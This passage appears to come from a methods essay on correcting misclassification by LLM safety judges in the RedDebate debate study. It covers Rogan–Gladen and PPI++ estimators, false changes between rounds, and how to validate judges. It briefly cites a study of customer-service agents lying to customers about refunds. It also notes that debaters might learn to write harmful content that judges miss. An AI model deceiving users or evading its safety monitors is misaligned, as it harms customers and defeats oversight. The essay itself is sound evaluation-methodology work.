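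Even with the right reading, s could be between 53% and 69% because of rounding. The true rate could then be between 52% and 70% without debate, and between 24% and 32% with it.

Sampling error widens these ranges. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance of the corrected rate as

[q(1 − q)/n + p²·s(1 − s)/m + (1 − p)²·f(1 − f)/r] / (s − f)²

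Here n is the number of turns the judge labelled, and m and r are the numbers of unsafe and safe turns in the human check. RedDebate has 1,200 answers without debate, 3,600 with it, and about 66 unsafe and 249 safe turns in the human check. The margins of error are about 14 points either side of 59% and 7 points either side of 27%. For the 59% figure, more than 80% of the variance comes from the 66 unsafe turns, so labelling more unsafe turns by hand would reduce the margin of error, while judging more answers would hardly change it.

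These margins are too narrow because they treat turns as independent. The interval is also rough. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's original interval performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation.

The reduction is more certain than either rate. If the true value of s is below 0.61, both corrected rates rise, and the rate without debate rises more. The order of the two methods can't reverse as long as the judge has the same error rates on both.

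### Did the judge make the same errors with and without debate?

That condition may not hold. Asad and colleagues' human check covered debate turns but no standalone answers, and a blunt standalone answer could be easier to recognise as unsafe than a turn that begins by thanking two other debaters. When the errors differ between groups, Edwards and colleagues recommend using separate values of s and f for each group.

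The improvement would remain even if Llama Guard's error rates differed greatly between standalone answers and debate turns. If it caught every unsafe standalone answer and f stayed at 0.06, the true rate without debate would be 0.327 / 0.94, or 35%, which is still above the 27% for Socratic debate. If s stayed at 0.61, Llama Guard would have to wrongly flag about 30% of safe standalone answers for the improvement to disappear. That seems unlikely, because standalone answers usually discuss attacks less than debate turns do.

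One pair of error rates can't fit all of RedDebate's results, because a flagged rate must lie between f and s. When Mistral answered alone, Llama Guard flagged 58.5% of its answers, which the formula corrects to 95% unsafe. That is possible but suspiciously high. In another experiment, Asad and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with a small Llama model as the Socratic agent, and the DeepSeek debater's opening answers had an error rate of 66.8%. The same debater had a rate of 44.8% when it answered alone, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The formula would correct 66.8% to 111%, which is impossible, so Llama Guard's sensitivity must have been higher than 61% on those opening answers.

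The opposite problem appears where flags are rare. In Socratic debates on CoSafe, Llama Guard flagged 4.5% of the first group's turns, so its false-alarm rate there can't be as high as 6%. If it still catches 61% of unsafe turns (s = 0.61), the true share of unsafe turns could be anywhere from 0%, if every flag was a false alarm, to 7.4%, if none was. If it catches only 30% because the harm in CoSafe is more indirect, the upper end rises to 15%.

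Edwards and colleagues' own example has the same problem. In a survey, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, but the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself, mainly because the study measuring the test's false-alarm rate had only 32 participants without HIV. For CoSafe debates, researchers would therefore need many more human labels on safe turns, whereas for HarmBench they mostly need labels on unsafe turns.

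The correction also can't account for missing answers. Guardrail memory caused technical errors in 25% of Phi's HarmBench responses. Asad and colleagues excluded these, so Phi's reported rate of 2.0% covers only the other 75%. If Llama Guard had flagged the missing responses as often as it flagged Phi's answers without memory (21.6%), the overall rate would be 6.9%, before any correction for judge errors.

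### Where the formula breaks down

The formula divides by s − f, so small errors are magnified when s and f are nearly equal. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected rate then becomes unstable and its interval can widen sharply. For Llama Guard on RedDebate's turns, s − f is about 0.55, so a one-point error in the flagged rate becomes a 1.8-point error in the corrected rate. For GPT-4o-mini, s − f is about 0.39, and the same error becomes 2.6 points. The formula can't usefully correct the results of a judge near chance level, like Llama Guard 3 on HAJailBench, because it flags safe and unsafe content at almost the same rate.

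If a judge flags nothing, the formula returns zero whatever the judge's sensitivity, assuming no false alarms, so it can't show how much the judge missed. The judge flagged nothing in one dataset in *Catching One in Five* (2026), which tested judges on multi-turn agents that handle transactions. RedDebate also reports a HarmBench error rate of 0.0% for Gemma with both prompt lessons and parameter training.

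A reported rate near zero can tell us about the true rate if somebody has measured the judge's sensitivity, so *Catching One in Five* goes too far in concluding that such a rate is uninformative. With a sensitivity of 0.2 and a true rate of 5%, a judge would flag 12 of 1,200 turns on average, so finding none would be good evidence that the true rate was lower. The paper's conclusion holds when the sensitivity might be close to zero, for instance because the debaters have learned to write harmful content that the judge doesn't recognise.

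The sensitivity and the flagged rate must also describe the same unit. *Catching One in Five* estimates that if a judge flags one turn in ten, between 29% and 56% of turns may be defective, but it calls this only an illustration because it measured sensitivity on patterns of defects, not on turns. Single-turn values also can't be used to correct RedDebate's rate for whole debates, because false alarms build up over the nine turns of a debate. Llama Guard flagged something in 68 of 120 HarmBench debates (57%), and putting that rate into the formula with the single-turn values s = 0.61 and f = 0.06 would give a misleading estimate that 92% of debates contained unsafe content.

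One alternative, called PPI++, starts from the human labels:

corrected rate = human rate in the checked sample + λ × (flagged rate in all turns − flagged rate in the checked sample)

The number λ sets how much weight the estimate gives the judge. In RedDebate's check, people found 21.0% of turns unsafe and Llama Guard flagged 17.5%. Across all the Socratic debates, Llama Guard flagged 21.0%, which matches the human figure by coincidence. With λ = 1, the estimate is this overall rate plus the gap between people and Llama Guard in the check, or 21.0 + (21.0 − 17.5) = 24.5%. This is a little below the 27% from the Rogan–Gladen formula.

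PPI++ requires the checked turns to be a random sample of the debates whose results it corrects, and Asad and colleagues don't report how they chose theirs. The Rogan–Gladen formula doesn't require a random sample, because a sample with too many unsafe turns can still give the right s and f. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that researchers can reuse s and f for other models, provided the judge has the same error rates on all of them. That assumption is doubtful for debates, so a new human-checked sample from each debate method is safer with either formula.

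### False changes between rounds

Judge errors can raise RedDebate's agreement rate, the share of answer pairs that go from unsafe to safe, even if no debater changes. Suppose 30% of turns are unsafe and the judge's errors are independent between rounds.

| What both answers really are | Share of pairs | Chance of a flag, then a pass | Apparent corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 30% | 0.61 × 0.39 = 23.8% | 7.1% of all pairs |
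| Safe | 70% | 0.06 × 0.94 = 5.6% | 3.9% of all pairs |

In total, about 11% of pairs would look like corrections. In Asad and colleagues' main HarmBench results, the overall rates run from 10.3% to 17.5%. The 10.3% is for models that revised their own answers without a debate. The lowest rate for a debate in those results is 12.3%, but some of the paper's other HarmBench debates have lower ones, such as 8.9% for the Devil–Angel format in the group that included GPT-OSS-20B. In this example the judge flags 22.5% of turns, so about half of the flagged answers would appear to be fixed in the next round.

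Medical statisticians described this problem decades ago. In *Estimating disease rates from a diagnostic test*, Yanagawa and Gladen (1984) found that giving the same imperfect test twice, at different times, substantially distorts the measured rates of new illness and recovery. *Selection and Misclassification Biases in Longitudinal Studies* gives an example in which 5% of animals are ill at the start and the true rate of new cases is 0.10. A test that detects 70% of ill animals and wrongly flags 15.5% of healthy ones gives a rate of 0.22.

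If the judge's error rates stay the same, false changes happen equally often in both directions. In the example, another 11% of pairs would go from safe to unsafe, and the flagged rate wouldn't change. Random errors can therefore inflate the agreement rate without producing the falling error rates that Asad and colleagues also report. An agreement rate means little unless the opposite rate is reported too.

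The 11% false-change rate is also too high if the judge repeats its mistakes. If Llama Guard misses an attack behind an educational disclaimer in round one, it will probably miss a similar one in round two, and two identical mistakes won't be counted as a change. If the judge's errors in consecutive rounds have a correlation of c, the false-change rate is 11% × (1 − c). The rate would be about 5.5% at c = 0.5 and zero at c = 1.

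Asad and colleagues' experiment with different numbers of rounds suggests that the judge's errors repeat from one round to the next. Llama Guard flagged 36.8% of answers in one-round debates and 31.5% across both rounds of two-round debates. In the two-round debates, the agreement rate, which is the share of answer pairs that went from unsafe to safe, was 16.3%. If the opening answers were flagged at the same 36.8% rate in both settings, the second-round rate was 26.2%, a fall of 10.6 points. In that case, only 5.7% of pairs went from safe to unsafe. Independent errors, with sensitivity s = 0.61 and false-positive rate f = 0.06, would have made that share at least 12%.

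This also limits how many of the apparent corrections are false. If false changes are equally common in both directions, they account for no more than about 5.7 of the 16.3 points, and most of the corrections are real. The estimate is rough because debates of different lengths seem to be separate runs. Independent errors would fit the results only if the opening rate in the two-round debates had been almost four points lower.

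On CoSafe, the agreement rate is much weaker evidence. Socratic debates among the first group had a flagged rate of 4.5% and an agreement rate of 3.8%. If every turn were safe and all the flags were independent false alarms, the agreement rate would be 0.045 × 0.955, or 4.3%.

Judge errors also inflate the apparent disagreement between debaters. Asad and colleagues measure "diversity" by whether a round contains both a safe and an unsafe answer, and it rose from 39% with three debaters to 57% with five. If every answer were safe, independent false alarms alone would create such a mix in 17% of rounds with three debaters and 27% with five. Some of the increase in diversity may therefore come from the judge having more answers to misclassify.

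### How to check a judge on debates

A better check than RedDebate's would start by sampling turns by the judge's label and the round. A purely random sample contains few unsafe turns, which are needed to estimate the judge's sensitivity. Sampling by label fixes this, but the researcher then has to weight the results. The next table uses invented human labels for 3,600 turns, of which the judge flagged 21%.

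| Judge's label | All turns | Turns people checked | Found unsafe | Estimated unsafe among all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 756 | 200 | 158 (79%) | 597 |
| Passed | 2,844 | 200 | 27 (13.5%) | 384 |

Each checked turn that the judge flagged represents about four turns, while each one it passed represents about 14. With these weights, the judge caught an estimated 597 of 981 unsafe turns, a sensitivity of 61%. The unweighted counts, 158 of 185, would overstate the sensitivity at 85%. The weighted counts put the unsafe rate at 981 of 3,600 turns, or 27%, without the Rogan–Gladen formula. Drawing separate samples from each round would also show whether the judge gets worse as the debate goes on.

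At least two people should label every sampled turn without seeing the judge's verdict or knowing which debate method produced it. The researcher should then publish all four counts for each round and method, along with how often the labellers agreed.

Researchers need to finalize the judge's instructions and any cut-off before they collect the last set of human labels. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) does this well, although it covers customer-service agents rather than debates. Its judges decide whether an agent lied to a customer about something the customer was owed, such as a refund. A lie counts only if the judge supplies a quotation that software can find in the agent's own words. A debate judge could easily adopt this rule.

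Two people labelled 60 of these conversations without seeing any judge's output, then settled their disagreements. The researchers used 30 of the conversations for development. The other 30 came from different experimental conditions, and the annotators labelled them only after the researchers had finalized the judge's prompt. To qualify, a judge needed a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.70 and a "false-positive rate" of at most 15% on both sets. Each of the five candidates graded both sets three times to measure its stability, but stability wasn't a condition for qualifying. Only GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 qualified.

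The "false-positive rate" here is the share of the judge's lie labels that people rejected. It isn't f, so using it in the correction formula would give a wrong answer. In RedDebate, people rejected about 27% of Llama Guard's flags and 45% of GPT-4o-mini's. Their kappas were about 0.58 and 0.41, so neither judge would have qualified.

A debate study should avoid two weaknesses in the entry conditions. First, they set no minimum for sensitivity. If 20% of turns are unsafe, a judge that never raises a false alarm can reach a kappa of 0.70 while catching only about 59% of the unsafe turns. Second, the development and held-out sets are so small that a single verdict can change a kappa by roughly 0.08. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.638 on the development set and 1.000 on the held-out set, so it failed the entry conditions by about one conversation.

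Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole debates, because turns from the same debate resemble one another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) combines this kind of resampling with the correction for judge errors. Its judge decided whether pairs of comments from scientific reviews were similar, with a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94. In each of 10,000 repetitions, the researchers drew 82 papers at random with replacement, kept all the pairs from each drawn paper together, redrew the sensitivity and specificity to reflect their small samples, and applied the correction formula. RedDebate's methods all use the same 400 prompts, so a debate researcher would draw prompts instead of papers and keep every method's debate on a prompt together. The human-checked turns should also be resampled by whole debate.

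Finally, a second judge that passed the same check can relabel the stored debates. In the deception study, lie rates based on Claude Haiku 4.5's labels differed from those based on GPT-5.1's by 6.8 points on average and by up to 16, although both judges had passed. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not passed, differed by only 3.4. By every judge's labels, agents lied more often when instructed to than when they only had an incentive, so the choice of judge affected this comparison much less than the rates. Part of Claude Haiku's difference arose because the software counted badly formatted verdicts as "no lie", and excluding them reduced the average difference to 5.4 points. The equivalent mistake in a debate study would be to record an unreadable verdict as a safe turn.
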